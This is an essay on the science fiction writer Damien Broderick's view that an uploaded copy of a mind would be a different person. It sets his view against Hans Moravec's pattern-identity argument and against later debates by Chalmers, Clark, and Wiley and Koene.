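# Damien Broderick on mind uploading, Hans Moravec and personal identity

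## Broderick, The Spike and Moravec's case that a faithful copy is you

Damien Broderick (1944–2025) was an Australian science fiction writer, critic and science writer who wrote or edited some 74 books. His doctorate, from Deakin University, compared how scientific, literary and science fictional texts work. He was a senior fellow at the University of Melbourne for several years and the science fiction editor of the Australian magazine *Cosmos* from 2005 to 2010. *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* credits him with the genre's first use of the term "virtual reality", in his 1982 novel *The Judas Mandala*. His best-known work as a futurist is *The Spike*, published in Australia in 1997. Blackford and Broderick (2014) call it "the first general treatment of the Singularity" in *Intelligence Unbound*, a collection of essays on uploaded and machine minds that they edited.

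The Spike is Broderick's name for the technological singularity, the point where change becomes too fast to foresee. In *Excerpts from The Spike*, Broderick (2001) draws on the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge. He argues that once a machine of human ability takes charge of its own development, doubling its speed and storage every eighteen months or faster, a superhuman machine will follow almost at once, and nobody living beforehand can say what it will do. Broderick expected the curve of progress to turn vertical some time between 2030 and 2100. On his own "bogosity" scale, which runs from zero for evolution and quantum theory to 10 for the flat Earth, he gave the climb toward the singularity a provisional 5. A revised American edition followed in 2001. Broderick (2001) described the changes since he wrote the original in 1996 in *Re: The Spike*, a post to the Extropians list,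 which was the email list of a 1990s transhumanist movement whose members hoped to outgrow human biology through technology. The new edition had an easier opening, fresher examples, and a long closing chapter on how and when various thinkers expected a singularity to occur.

### Uploading

One of the technologies Broderick expected is uploading, which means copying a brain's structure and activity into a computer that then runs the mind. Some writers call it whole brain emulation and others, confusingly, downloading.

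The method of copying matters to the question of who wakes up afterwards. Destructive uploading destroys the original brain, during the scan or later, so that only the computer version continues. A non-destructive scan leaves the original alive, so two beings can then claim the same name and memories. In gradual replacement, artificial parts replace small pieces of a working brain until none of the original is left. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) distinguishes replacing the brain's parts over time from scanning the brain and loading the result into a computer. He thinks either method would probably produce an enhanced nonbiological system.

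Broderick thought mind uploading would happen, but he did not accept that the upload would be the same person as the original. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that it would be, first in a 1986 essay and then in his book *Mind Children* (1988).

### The robot surgeon

In *After Life*, an article adapted from his book *Mind Children*, Moravec (1989) asks the reader to imagine lying on an operating table with the skull anaesthetised but the brain awake. A robot surgeon opens the skull and places on the brain's surface a hand covered with microscopic instruments and connected by cable to a computer. Magnetic resonance measurements build a chemical map of the first few millimetres of tissue, while antennas pick up the pulses passing among the neurons. The surgeon uses these readings and a thorough general knowledge of brain structure to write a program that models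 the top layer. The program receives the same inputs as the tissue, and patient and surgeon compare the outputs. A screen highlights any discrepancy, and the surgeon adjusts the program until the match is nearly perfect.

The patient is then given a button. While the patient holds it down, electrodes in the surgeon's hand override the tissue and send the program's output to the rest of the brain instead. The patient presses and releases the button repeatedly and should notice no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, cuts away the idle cells and sucks them out. The hand sinks a fraction of a millimetre and starts on the next layer, whose simulation communicates with the one above it and with what is left of the brain. When the skull is empty, the surgeon lifts out its hand, and the abandoned body goes into spasms and dies. After a moment of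 quiet and darkness, the patient opens their eyes in a new body.

The earlier version, in *Dualism Through Reductionism* (Moravec, 1986), differs in its engineering. The surgeon works through clumps of about 100 neurons, using tiny relays to switch each clump out and its simulation in. This version also includes the button, and its point is the same: the patient never loses consciousness "or even your train of thought".

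The story is very persuasive. The procedure has no moment at which the patient plausibly dies, so a reader who insists that the patient does die has to name the layer at which it happened. The button is weaker evidence than it first seems. It tests whether the simulation sends the right signals to the rest of the brain, and if it does, the patient will report no difference even if something that matters has been lost. The story therefore supports the claim that a mind's workings could pass into a machine without interruption, but settling whose mind it is requires a further argument.

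That argument matters more when Moravec drops the surgery. "For the squeamish", he writes, the scan could happen all at once, with a new you ready while you wait. The old body is still lying there, so the moment of transfer can be identified. He expects some to say that the real person remains inside the old body, and he calls this an understandable misconception that comes from tying a person's identity to one irreplaceable body. In his view, a person dies only when the last copy is erased, and "a faithful copy is exactly as good as the original."

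Moravec lists other routes. In one, a surgeon severs the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres between the brain's hemispheres, and connects the cut ends to a computer by cable. The computer passes the traffic along, learns to think as the two halves do, and takes over their functions as the brain fades with age. Another route requires no brain surgery or scan of the tissue. A portable computer, worn perhaps like eyeglasses, starts with a program of human universals and the wearer's genetic makeup, and perhaps monitors brainwaves. It observes the wearer for decades, until it can anticipate their every move and fool their friends on the telephone. When the wearer dies, it goes into a mechanical body and carries on. This last copy is faithful only in a loose sense. The theory of identity Moravec goes on to give is about the processes in a person's head, and a machine could predict everything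 the person does by quite different processes.

### Pattern identity and body identity

Moravec fairly states the objection of people who grant that the copying would work exactly as he describes. They say that the result is a new person, a "self-deluded imposter", and that the original has died if the process destroys it. He calls this the body identity position, which holds that the stuff of a human body defines a person, so only continuity of that stuff preserves the person. He argues instead for pattern identity, which holds that the essence of a person is "the pattern and the process going on in my head and body", whatever machinery supports them. He writes, "If the process is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is mere jelly."

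The most familiar argument for this is that the body constantly replaces its own matter. Moravec observes in *Mind Children* that people eat and excrete, that old cells die and new ones replace them, and that even long-lived cells keep rebuilding their parts. Everyone agrees that the person remains through these changes, so identity can't require the same matter.

The 1986 essay adds a thought experiment from science fiction, the matter transmitter. The machine scans a traveller, knocks the atoms out one by one, and sends a description to a receiver, which builds a duplicate from local atoms. A believer in body identity would call this an execution device. Moravec argues that the pattern travels from the dissolving body through the beam into new matter without ever ceasing to exist. He himself notes that the traveller is dead if nobody turns on the receiver. If two receivers respond, two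 people walk out, and he says both are the traveller. He thinks this is puzzling only because one person has always meant one body.

To make that reply less strange, he compares a person to a message. The sentence "I am not jelly" goes from his brain to a keyboard, through circuits and wires, and into many printed books. It is still one message, and it survives until the last written version is lost and nobody can reconstruct it from memory. Changing it to "I am not peanut butter" would create a second message.

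Because a person, unlike a sentence, keeps changing, Moravec argues that two copies are one person at the instant of copying but begin to diverge at once. If you kill either of them immediately, nobody has died, since the other can still do everything the traveller might have done. If you let both live for a year and then kill one, "you are the murderer of a unique ..." Between these cases, the loss comes in degrees. He admits that it is about as hard to say when two copies become two people as when a fetus becomes a person. A recent backup should therefore comfort someone in danger, because most of that person would survive an accident. If it doesn't, Moravec blames an instinct left over from our "one-copy past", which he considers no better a guide to reality than fear of flying is to the safety of aircraft.

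Moravec takes the idea further. In some designs for parallel computers, processes move between processors in the middle of a calculation, so an uploaded mind might run on different hardware from moment to moment. A programmer might also rewrite the mind's program into an equivalent one that takes fewer steps, much as the young Gauss added the numbers from 1 to 100 by noticing that they form fifty pairs that each sum to 101. After enough rewriting, nothing in the machine would correspond part for part to the original brain, but Moravec holds that the person would still be intact, since "Soul is in the mathematical equivalence". The essay's title reflects this argument, which starts from the reductionist assumption that mind is entirely the product of interacting matter and concludes that a mind can leave any particular matter behind.

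Stripped of its illustrations, the argument is short:

1. A person is a pattern of mental processes.
2. An accurate enough upload carries on that pattern.
3. Therefore the upload is that person.

Moravec's conclusion depends on his claim about what a person is. The robot surgeon, the scanner and the tuning of the simulation support only the claim that a machine could carry on the pattern, which his imagined objector already concedes. The turnover of matter defeats the view that a person needs the same atoms, but it leaves open whether a matching pattern is enough. A living body replaces its matter gradually while the whole goes on working, which is much closer to what the robot surgeon does than to a scanner building a second brain from a description of the first. One could therefore accept that a person survives the surgeon's procedure but not the scanner's, without believing that a person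 is a fixed collection of atoms.

The comparison with a message does not close this gap, because a message can exist in many places at once, and whether a person can is the matter in dispute. Moravec's own wording is more modest than his slogans. He claims that it is "most useful" to count one message, and he asks for "intellectual acceptance" of pattern identity. On this reading, he is recommending a way of thinking for a world in which minds can be copied. Its merits are that it explains why people survive the turnover of their matter, resolves the case of the two receivers without favouring either, and explains why the answer feels wrong.

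### Mind children

Moravec had a practical reason for wanting uploading to preserve the person. He considered it an "annoying certainty" that superintelligent machines would overtake humans in every area. *Mind Children* is named after these machines, which he expects to succeed biological humans as their descendants. In his account of how this succession comes about, natural selection produced nervous systems that could learn, learning animals began to pass on what they had discovered, and human culture then came to change far faster than genes. When machines can think as well as people, culture will no longer need human bodies to carry it, and the machines will design their own, cleverer offspring.

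Moravec bases his estimate of the computing power this requires on the retina. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, each carrying about ten results a second, and a computer vision program needs at least 100 instructions to produce one such result. That makes a billion instructions a second for the retina. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec multiplies by 10,000, a compromise with no deeper justification than being the geometric mean of those two ratios. This gives 10 trillion instructions a second, which he expected personal computers to reach in about forty years.

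People who wanted to keep up with such machines would have only poor alternatives to uploading. Genetic engineers could breed better humans, but they would still have protein bodies and slow neurons, and Moravec calls them "just a second-rate kind of robot". A brain transplanted into a robot body would keep its fixed intelligence. Without something better, long-lived humans would spend ages listening to their "artificial progeny" describe new discoveries in baby-talk.

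An upload, by contrast, could think a thousand times faster, travel by laser, keep backups and trade memories with other minds. Pattern identity creates its own problem here. It implies that a person can survive the move into a machine, but gives little assurance that they will stay recognisable there for long. In the long run, Moravec says, people will remember mostly other people's experiences, and the idea of a separate self will blur. The 1986 essay concludes that it makes "no ultimate difference" whether machines carry human heritage forward alone or together with uploaded humans, since competition will shape both into the same thing.

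### Broderick as a reader of Moravec

Broderick knew this work and recommended it. In November 1997, in an Extropians list thread on neurochips and the uploading stories of the Australian novelist Greg Egan, a newcomer asked whether Moravec was a good place to start. Broderick (1997), in *Oz & extropian fiction*, answered "An excellent place" and looked forward to Moravec's long-delayed next book. *The Spike* had already presented some of Moravec's later ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky (1997), in *Review of "The Spike"*, a post to the same list, counted "Moravec's description of Exes" among the things in the book that were new to him. Exes are ex-humans who seek their future in space, and they appear in *Robot* (1999), the book Broderick was waiting for. Broderick evidently kept following Moravec's work well after *Mind Children*, and in 2000 he cited him as a forecaster of when machines would reach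 human ability.

A reader's review and Broderick's own posts are the sources here for what *The Spike* says about uploading and identity. *Books : reviews* (2001), a review page at the University of York, says the 1997 edition contains "arguments about an uploaded me not being me", which the reviewer expects to fade once the technology becomes routine. The book also contains a debate on uploading between two correspondents whom Broderick calls Pelagius and Augustine. In an earlier post also titled *Re: The Spike*, Broderick (1997) identified Pelagius as John Clark, a regular on the list, and in 2001 he remarked that Clark "has some scary ideas about uploading". The publisher describes the book differently, telling buyers that they will become effectively immortal by uploading their minds or perfecting their bodies. The reviewer is a better guide than this sales copy because he or she had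 read the book.

Broderick no longer mentions Moravec in his 2014 introduction to *Intelligence Unbound*, though its references include the mathematician I.J. Good and several novelists. The book's second introduction, by the philosopher Russell Blackford, opens its discussion of the future with Moravec, quoting *Mind Children* several times before turning to *Robot*. Broderick still makes an argument that readers of *Mind Children* would recognise. The atoms in our cells are regularly replaced as we eat, drink and excrete, he writes, so why object if a mind moves to another kind of matter? Many writers on personal identity make this point, so he need not have taken it from Moravec. He uses it to make uploading seem less outlandish, and two pages later, under the heading "Is my copy me?", he asks why anyone should care about the copy's good fortune.

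## Broderick's view that a copy of him would be someone else

Broderick was a materialist about the mind, so his refusal to identify with his copy did not come from doubts about machines. In his introduction to Blackford and Broderick's collection, he takes mind, passion and soul to be "the body at work", and he sees nothing to prevent people from mapping that organisation onto a faster and more durable material. He quotes the science fiction writer Charles Platt, who compared stored brain data to a videodisc because it does nothing without the right architecture to run it. Broderick thought that a running copy could be a person.

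### What an upload would need

Broderick calls a supercomputer that holds a complete description of your brain "mindless" until someone connects it to a world. It needs incoming data like that from your eyes, ears, taste buds and internal sensors, and outgoing channels that let the emulated brain hold, stroke and chew things. Once it has these, he writes, the simulated you will surely feel itself to be a person, and to be you. Its body might be a humanoid robot with stereo cameras, hinged arms, gripping fingers and prosthetic legs, or a virtual one in a simulated world that the computer draws in full detail only where you are looking. He thinks vision already works in much the same way.

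Years earlier, Broderick had argued against the idea that an uploaded copy would lack a soul. The critic Mark Dery ended *Escape Velocity* (1996), his book on cyberculture, with the worry that uploaded people might find "an ineffable something" lost in translation. His example was a character in Pat Cadigan's novel *Synners* who roams cyberspace and cannot remember what having a body feels like. Broderick (1999), in *Wertheim on extropians*, answered that an upload would feel disembodied only if "a cretin with no understanding of the sensory basis of cognition" had done the work. He dismissed the ineffable something as "crude animism" and likened belief in it to the bigot's suspicion that women, Jews and black people lack whatever makes a true human. A day later he complained that even some members of the Extropians list believed in it.

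In 1996 Broderick also distanced himself from John Searle, the American philosopher who argued that running a program is never enough to produce a mind. In Searle's best-known example, a man in a room answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book but understands none of them. Russell Blackford explains why this matters for uploading in the second introduction to Blackford and Broderick. A computer model of a tornado cannot knock down a tree, however detailed it is, and if a model of a brain likewise only simulates thinking, an upload is nobody at all. But if thinking is a kind of computation, a machine that performs the same computation really thinks. Broderick held the second view, and he insisted that asking *who* the upload is does not make someone a hostile "upload skeptic". By 2014 he was a little less sure about consciousness. Just as a locomotive outpulls a horse without resembling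 one, he thought, very powerful machines might lack consciousness or have a different kind.

Broderick thought that a perfected body might keep the reader alive, but that uploading would make somebody else immortal. His publisher blurred this distinction between saving a mind and making one by promising immortality to buyers of *The Spike*. In *Death be not proud*, a post to the Extropians list, Robert Bradbury (2001) described Broderick "squirming" in the latest edition over the claim that the upload "isn't him". Bradbury, who was happy to identify with his own copies, added that he had yet to see any substantive argument for that claim.

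### The lethal injection and the teleporter

Broderick stated this refusal most clearly in two posts to the list in the autumn of 1996. On 31 October he replied to James Rogers, who had imagined a perfect copy of someone's brain structure running on an "Acme Ultracomputer X-1000" and thought it would start a second thread of consciousness, leaving the first in the brain. Broderick agreed that "obviously a non-destructive copy of a functioning person is another person". He then imagined being offered a perfect copy of himself, or even an improved one, if he accepted a lethal injection. He said he would "mutter a very rude word and go home", even if offered ten copies or a hundred.

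Broderick thinks that none of a hundred faithful copies would be him, so making more of them wouldn't help him survive. The number is a useful detail because, if a faithful copy were as good as the original, a hundred ought to be a very safe way to survive.

However, his argument is missing a step. His "obviously" applies to a copy made while the original lives on, but the injection kills the original. To extend the claim to that case, he needs the premise that whether the copy is Broderick cannot depend on whether the original is still alive. The premise is plausible, but he doesn't state it, and some theories of identity deny it. He also concedes that, in a sense, the passage of time creates "a destructive, updated copy of each of us". If ordinary ageing is a kind of destructive copying, he has to explain why people survive ageing but not the other kind.

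In the same post he attacked the physicist Frank Tipler, who claimed in *The Physics of Immortality* that a perfect atom-for-atom emulation of you would be continuous with you, and so would be you, even if someone built it 100 billion years from now. Broderick called this Tipler's "most absurd sophistry". Anders Sandberg, later a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied the next day that Tipler's claim was only "weird ontology". He cited the no-cloning theorem of quantum physics, which rules out duplicating an unknown quantum state while keeping the original. Sandberg thought a truly perfect emulation probably would be you, on a sufficiently Platonic view of matter. Even if he was right, this is little help to anyone planning to upload, because a computer running a model of a brain is nowhere near being in the same quantum state as the brain.

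Five days later Broderick discussed matter transmission in response to John Clark, who had asked whether an observer could tell a fast upload from a slow one. Broderick answered that of course an observer could not, but that the question took an outsider's view rather than that of the person being uploaded. He wanted to know whether that person would be prepared to die so that an exact copy could exist elsewhere.

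Broderick's example comes from James Patrick Kelly's story "Think Like a Dinosaur". Aliens own a machine that scans a traveller in one pod and builds a double in another at the far end. The scan does the traveller no harm, but the aliens require that the one left behind be killed. Broderick says he would go "kicking and screaming", and that having a double in the receiving pod would not reconcile him at all. He argues that the man himself can tell which one he is "as they strip you down", even if an onlooker might be unable to tell him from his perfect clone.

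The story separates the copying from the killing, which happen together in an ordinary teleporter. When the machine dissolves the traveller during the scan, it is easy to describe the whole process as a journey. If the killing comes ten minutes after the copying, somebody is there to object. *Timeless Identity* discusses a similar argument, which the British philosopher Derek Parfit described without endorsing. An improved scanner sends your description to Mars and leaves you standing on Earth. The person on Mars now looks like a mere copy, so, the argument goes, using the old teleporter must have been murder all along. *Timeless Identity* argues that nothing makes the person on Earth the privileged original. The original atoms can't do so, because in physics there are no particular atoms that could carry a person's identity.

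That is a good reply to someone who thinks identity lies in atoms, but Broderick didn't think so. He accepted that the body replaces its atoms all the time, and he valued the unbroken working of the whole. The reply still leaves him something to explain, because the double's first thoughts also follow from the traveller's last ones, by way of a scanner.

### Two conditions and an exception

Broderick's "bottom line" in the November post is that physical continuity and the general continuity of the brain's processes together give people their sense of remaining the same. They let us believe that the person who wakes tomorrow is the one who went to sleep tonight. On this continuity view, a person survives through an unbroken physical and mental history, and even an exact likeness is not enough without it.

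Strictly, he says only that continuity creates our *sense* of identity, which is a claim about psychology. But he meant more than that, since he refuses both the injection and the teleporter knowing that the copy would have the same sense of identity as he does. He also admits that a "destructive-uploading expert" could soothe his dread by lying to him about what was going to happen. If he cared only about feeling continuous, he would have no reason to mind the lie, but he writes, "I'd rather not be deceived in that way".

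Broderick allows one exception. He would accept the teleporter if he remained in perfect, continuous connection with his double throughout. He says he would soon get used to it, and that it would be like dozing off on a jet and waking up in another town. This concedes more than it seems to, because the body in the sending pod still dies and the body in the receiving pod is made of new matter. Unless the link itself counts as physical continuity, he has given up the first of his two conditions and is relying only on the continuity of mental process.

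Broderick was uncomfortable with such cases himself. He imagined perfectly telepathic twins and decided that the idea "doesn't quite work", because each twin occupies a different place as a visible actor and the loss of one body would devastate the mind they share. He also imagined everyone having a cloned double with resonating brain states, and found it hard to keep any empathy for the people involved. He thought Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* went further. Its doglike aliens each have one mind spread over several bodies, and the mind continues, somewhat altered, when one member dies and a different animal replaces it. Location still bothered Broderick five years later, in December 2001, when he wrote that two identical messages can change places without loss, but that two persons would "squeal when swapped".

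Broderick's own materialism creates a harder problem. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* contrasts two kinds of theory. Intuitive theories treat identity as a further fact beyond a person's physical and psychological characteristics, while reductive theories hold that it consists only of certain physical or psychological patterns. Following Parfit, the paper argues that personal survival matters only if the intuitive kind is right. Broderick's scorn for the ineffable something commits him to the reductive kind, with continuity among the facts that count. But if Parfit is right, it is hard to see why a break in continuity should be so terrible if everything else about the person continues. The kicking and screaming would make more sense from someone who believed in the further fact. The 1996 posts express the dread vividly but do little to justify it, so Bradbury had a point.

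### Egan's crystal

Broderick was calm about one procedure that ends by destroying the brain. He took it from the fiction of Greg Egan, whose "skin-crawling" thought experiments he admired. A crystal implanted in the brain echoes every brain state until it has learned to be you. Broderick says your consciousness is then running on a joint system, a little like two cerebral hemispheres in that each backs up the other. A surgeon then scoops out the brain. Broderick writes that this is no cause for alarm "to the unprejudiced", and that it would make no difference if the mirroring took place by radio, on a machine some distance away.

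It makes sense that Broderick exempts this case, because the process that was running on both brain and crystal continues on the crystal after the brain is gone, without a second person waking up in another pod.

In Egan's *Learning to Be Me* (1995), nearly everyone carries a small computer in the skull, called the jewel. It receives everything the senses deliver but has no control over the body. A second component, the teacher, compares the jewel's thoughts with the brain's and rebuilds the jewel slightly whenever they differ. Most people "switch" in their early thirties, when surgeons give the jewel control of the body, turn off the teacher, compare the outputs of jewel and brain for a week, and then discard the brain. At fourteen the narrator thinks, more or less as Broderick does, that there is only one person as long as the jewel and brain stay in step, and that this person has a spare,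 as people have two kidneys.

Two months before his operation, the narrator finds that he can no longer move his own hand. He realises that he is the jewel, and that his teacher has broken down. His will had only seemed to move his body, because the teacher kept correcting him to want whatever the brain was already doing. After the switch, the jewel controls the body, and the man with the brain spends his last week conscious and helpless. The clinic destroys the brain anyway. The narrator suspects that such cases are bound to happen now and then, because real neurons die and the jewel is designed not to imitate this.

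On this account, the brain and the jewel were never a joint system. Corrections ran only from brain to jewel, which produced two minds that agreed. Broderick's comparison with the hemispheres suggests signals passing in both directions, and so does the perfect connection he demanded of his double. If the link is that close, his calm is consistent with the rest of what he says. But if the machine only mirrors him, even perfectly and by radio, scooping out the brain looks very much like killing the man in the sending pod. Broderick would then have to explain why updating a copy every instant makes it him, given that he regards a copy made once as someone else.

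### The questions of 2014

Broderick came back to all this in the third and fourth sections of his introduction to Blackford and Broderick. In the third he asks four questions:

1. Is the uploaded personality conscious?
2. Is it you, your twin, or something unprecedented?
3. If a disaster destroys its hardware and someone installs the latest backup on a new machine, is that the same person as before, or another who remembers everything?
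4. Would you end your own stream of awareness so that this other person could wake to a potentially endless machine life?

Answering yes to the first question leaves the second open, as he had argued against Searle. The third raises the same problem for the upload itself. By Broderick's 1996 standard a restored backup is a new person, so backups would do little to protect the upload that perishes. When Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, asked in May 2001 whether an uploaded Broderick would dread moving to another computer, Broderick called it an empirical question that nobody could yet answer, and said it would depend on how the move felt from the inside. He drew a comparison with his own flat vision, the result of a childhood eye defect that doctors corrected too late. He could not know what seeing depth would be like, and perhaps an upload spread across many machines would find ordinary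 human consciousness just as flat.

The fourth section reuses the November 1996 post, in places almost word for word, but softens it. The post said that continuity helped to "create" our sense of identity, while the section says that it "does seem to support" our "current" sense of it. Broderick now calls the old question about dying for a copy "unsettled (and unsettling!)", and he answers "Possibly not" when he asks whether you would die to produce a dozen duplicates. He leaves out the post's kicking and screaming and its reference to Searle.

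He may have changed his mind, but the setting is enough to explain what he wrote. He was introducing a book by contributors who disagreed with one another, and he says that it privileges no single viewpoint. He even calls the philosophical question moot in a sense, since believers will buy the service anyway. In the main text he asks why emulations should regret their choice, when they share the memories and disposition of the people who made it. His doubts appear in a note, where he points out that in Norman Spinrad's *Deus X* they do regret it, and that the uploads in Egan's *Permutation City* tend to kill themselves on learning that they are copies.

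### Dying for a dozen copies

The introduction also contains an argument that the 1996 posts lack. Evolution, Broderick says, has favoured genes that build bodies which sustain and reproduce those genes. Animals therefore tend to be altruistic toward others that carry much of the same genotype. He doesn't give the equation behind this, but the usual one is Hamilton's rule, after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. A gene for self-sacrifice can spread when

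*rB* > *C*

where *C* is the cost to the one who makes the sacrifice, *B* is the benefit to the relatives, and *r* is their relatedness. For full siblings *r* is one half, so a death has to save more than two of them. For exact clones *r* is 1. Giving up one life to produce a dozen clones passes the test by twelve to one, with or without memories. "You the original might not be so ardent", Broderick remarks. He then gives the clones all your memories up to the present moment, and doubts that this would make you any keener to die.

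Broderick has shown that people's feelings about copies don't match what a simple count of genes would imply. This is unsurprising in creatures with what Moravec called a "one-copy past". Our ancestors would have benefited from a strong attachment to their own bodies whether or not a copy would have been the same person. Since we should expect people to be reluctant about copying either way, their reluctance isn't evidence about whether a copy would be the same person.

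The first half of the argument is also irrelevant to someone like Moravec, who thinks a person is a pattern of mental processes. A clone without your memories is an identical twin born later, and no defender of uploading says that your twin is you. Only the version with your memories is relevant, and Broderick says only that this offer might not appeal. His own example of young men who die for comrades with whom they share few genes weakens his case. He uses it to show that evolved feelings can "mistakenly" lead people to take strangers for kin. If so, those feelings can presumably also lead you to treat someone who is in fact yourself as a stranger.

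Broderick had recognized half of this in November 2001, when Finney asked whether agents who regularly restored themselves from backups would evolve to value their successors as they valued their own futures. "Of *course*", Broderick replied. Each would remember the scan, wake up feeling fine, and face the next one with more confidence. But he said this didn't make the conviction valid, just as a soldier's survival doesn't prove the existence of the God he prayed to. If the original is still alive, the copy will be just as certain that he is the original and owns the original's property.

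Finney replied to Broderick that no attitude to copying is valid or invalid, and that there is only behaviour that survives or doesn't. Where copying is easy, he expected selection to favour agents who copy themselves as often as possible and who, like ants, will die if two or more of their duplicates benefit enough. That is a reasonable forecast, but it doesn't settle whether a copy is the same person, because a belief can spread by being useful and still be false. Broderick was right to resist Finney's argument, but the same reasoning applies to the reluctance he appealed to in 2014. If a copy's confidence that it has survived is no evidence that it has, the original's horror at the injection is no evidence that he would not survive.

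## Where the two views part, and the replies Broderick received

### Two uploads and a videotape

On 4 November 1996, John Clark replied to a list member who insisted that uploading had to be gradual. Clark thought an experiment could settle the matter. He asked the list member to imagine getting to know two people, whom Clark would then take away and upload, one very slowly under ideal conditions and the other in an instant with a "gamma ray pulse laser". The list member could ask the two uploads anything and run any test on them. Clark argued that if scientists can find no difference between them, then there is none, and to say otherwise is superstition.

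Broderick complained that this was an outsider's view. A simpler fault in the test is that Clark compares one upload with another, and the two would match even if both methods killed the person being uploaded. At most, his test shows that fast uploading is no worse than slow.

*What am I?*, a story Clark posted to the list (Clark 1996), contains a better test. Its narrator has been through a duplicating machine and can't tell whether he is the original. He remembers the copy appearing three feet to his left. If the videotape of the experiment shows it appearing to the original's right, then he is the copy. He is afraid to look, and wonders whether he should mourn John Clark or just burn the tape. The story makes it seem unimportant which one he is, and perhaps it is. But the tape is ordinary physical evidence of a difference that no interview with either man could reveal. Clark has to accept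 that the difference exists, even if he says it doesn't matter.

The story also counts against Broderick's view. He had said that a man can tell himself from his perfect clone even if an onlooker can't, but in the story the man doesn't know which one he is, though the onlooker with the camera does. A traveller left behind in the sending pod knows which one he is because he recognises the pod. If he and his double were in matching rooms, neither could tell. Miriam English told the list in July 2001 that you wouldn't know which of the two was you even if you underwent the procedure yourself.

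The inside view at least raises the right question, namely what someone about to enter the scanner should expect. Clark's answer was cheerful. When Chris Hind asked which of two copies would be him, Clark (1996), in *Upload Rehearsal*, replied that both would be convinced they were him and both would be right. Two days later, Clark (1996), in *Uploading*, asked James Rogers in what sense he would be dead if something had his memories and was thinking his thoughts.

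Chalmers gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose he has an identical twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same conscious states. Chalmers survives if you kill the twin but dies if you kill him, although the twin may be some consolation. So having the same organisation is not enough to make someone the same person. Clark would probably have said that there was only one person to begin with, since Clark (1996) told Rogers that two copies of Microsoft Word in exactly the same state are one program, run inefficiently. But the twin was not made by scanning Chalmers, so a defender of pattern identity must either accept that a duplicate who arose by pure chance would be you, or add that the pattern has to come from you. Adding this requirement is sensible, but it makes identity depend partly on a person's history, as Broderick said it did.

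In another of his tests, Clark said that if two things can be swapped without any detectable change, they are the same, so an exact copy of him would be him. Broderick's remark that persons would squeal when swapped was his reply to this. Neither of them proves his point. Two new coins pass Clark's test, but they are still two coins. As for Broderick's reply, a man whom kidnappers move to another city in his sleep will squeal when he wakes, even though he is still the same man. Bradbury answered Broderick that it depends on how attached you are to one instantiation of yourself. You might wake with a different wife and job, in a different part of the solar system, but the technology would already have loaded whatever you needed to know about them.

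### Fast and slow

Clark's first test would be more useful if slow uploading were known to be safe, and several people on the list thought it was. In December 2000 a member named Emlyn compared slow uploading to an axe that has had three new heads and seven new handles. Harvey Newstrom agreed and said he would have no doubt that the result was "me". There would only ever be one person at a time, and nobody would have to be killed at the end.

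Chalmers turns this confidence into an argument for sudden uploading. Each month, silicon circuits that do the same job replace one per cent of Dave's brain, until after 100 months none of it is left. It is hard to believe that any one of these steps kills him. Chalmers can make the steps smaller, until anyone who insists that one does must say that replacing a single neuron is fatal. He then supposes that the process takes hours, with Dave awake. No small replacement interrupts Dave's consciousness, so a single stream runs through the whole procedure, and Chalmers takes this as very strong grounds for saying that Dave survives. The same seems to hold if the process takes minutes, or seconds. At the limit the machine replaces the whole brain at once, and it is hard to see why going from seconds to an instant should make the difference.

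He also gives an opposing argument. A scan that spares the brain leaves two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave, and it is natural to say that only BioDave is Dave. If so, it is hard to see how destroying BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave. Broderick's 1996 lethal-injection argument was missing this premise, that destroying the original cannot turn the copy into the original person. The reason to accept it is that otherwise your survival would depend on what happened to some other body.

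That is more of an argument than Bradbury had found in *The Spike*. But Bradbury was hard to satisfy, and in the same post he challenged the list to justify keeping oneself running at all once a superior machine could make better use of the matter and energy. The argument also doesn't settle the question. Chalmers thinks an optimist should reply that Dave survives as both beings without being identical to either, as Derek Parfit said of a person whose two hemispheres go into separate bodies. Chalmers leans toward optimism, but he would hesitate before a destructive scan and much prefers gradual uploading.

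In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, Wiley and Koene (2016) deny that gradual replacement is preferable to scan-and-copy. They are arguing against someone who accepts that both procedures would build the same artificial brain, down to the last atom, but says the patient would survive only the gradual one.

Wiley and Koene argue first from distance. An artificial neuron can't sit exactly where the old one sits, so each neuron's function has to move a few tens of microns. Over billions of neurons these moves add up to hundreds or even thousands of kilometres, so they think a few metres across an operating theatre can hardly matter. Their second argument is about speed. To finish gradual replacement in 100 days, the surgeons must replace 10,000 neurons every second, and to finish in one day, a million. Anyone who thinks that some speed is fatal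 has to say which, or else explain how a brain could house 30 per cent of the old person and 70 per cent of a new one. Wiley and Koene would drop the idea of such a mixture, because no measurement of the finished brain could detect it. They conclude that gradual replacement preserves the person only if scan-and-copy does too, and they favour the view that both do.

They anticipate the objection that this is the old puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain at a time never seems to turn a heap into something else. They reply that everyone agrees a heap differs from a single grain, whereas the question here is whether slow and fast uploading differ at all. That is true, but it doesn't help them much, because the lack of a sharp line between slow and fast can't settle that question. Their appeal to identical products also assumes that only the product matters, which Broderick denied. How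 something was made can matter too, as it does when a hand-painted copy is a forgery even though it looks exactly like the original.

*Uploads, Faxes, and You* (Goldwater 2021), which also compares people to paintings, attacks Chalmers's step from gradual to sudden uploading. As a child, Goldwater wondered why a sheet of paper was still there after his father had faxed it. The answer was that a fax machine sends instructions for printing another sheet. Replacing the original sheet bit by bit, however quickly, would not send a fax. Goldwater argues that replacing the parts of a brain is likewise not uploading, so surviving it is no reason to expect to survive a scan. If people are like paintings, an upload is a reproduction. A scan could preserve a person only if people are like novels, which exist equally in every copy.

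His distinction is clear as long as the new parts stay inside the skull. But in one version that Chalmers describes, the replacements run on a computer elsewhere and exchange signals with the rest of the brain. This is close to the two cases that Broderick accepted, Egan's crystal and the teleporter with a perfect connection. He allowed a new body in a new place in those cases, so he can't object to distance or to silicon. Only the connection separates the procedure he would accept from the one he would resist kicking and screaming. Wiley and Koene would ask how long it has to last and why, if an hour is enough, a second isn't, since a scanner is also connected to the brain while it scans.

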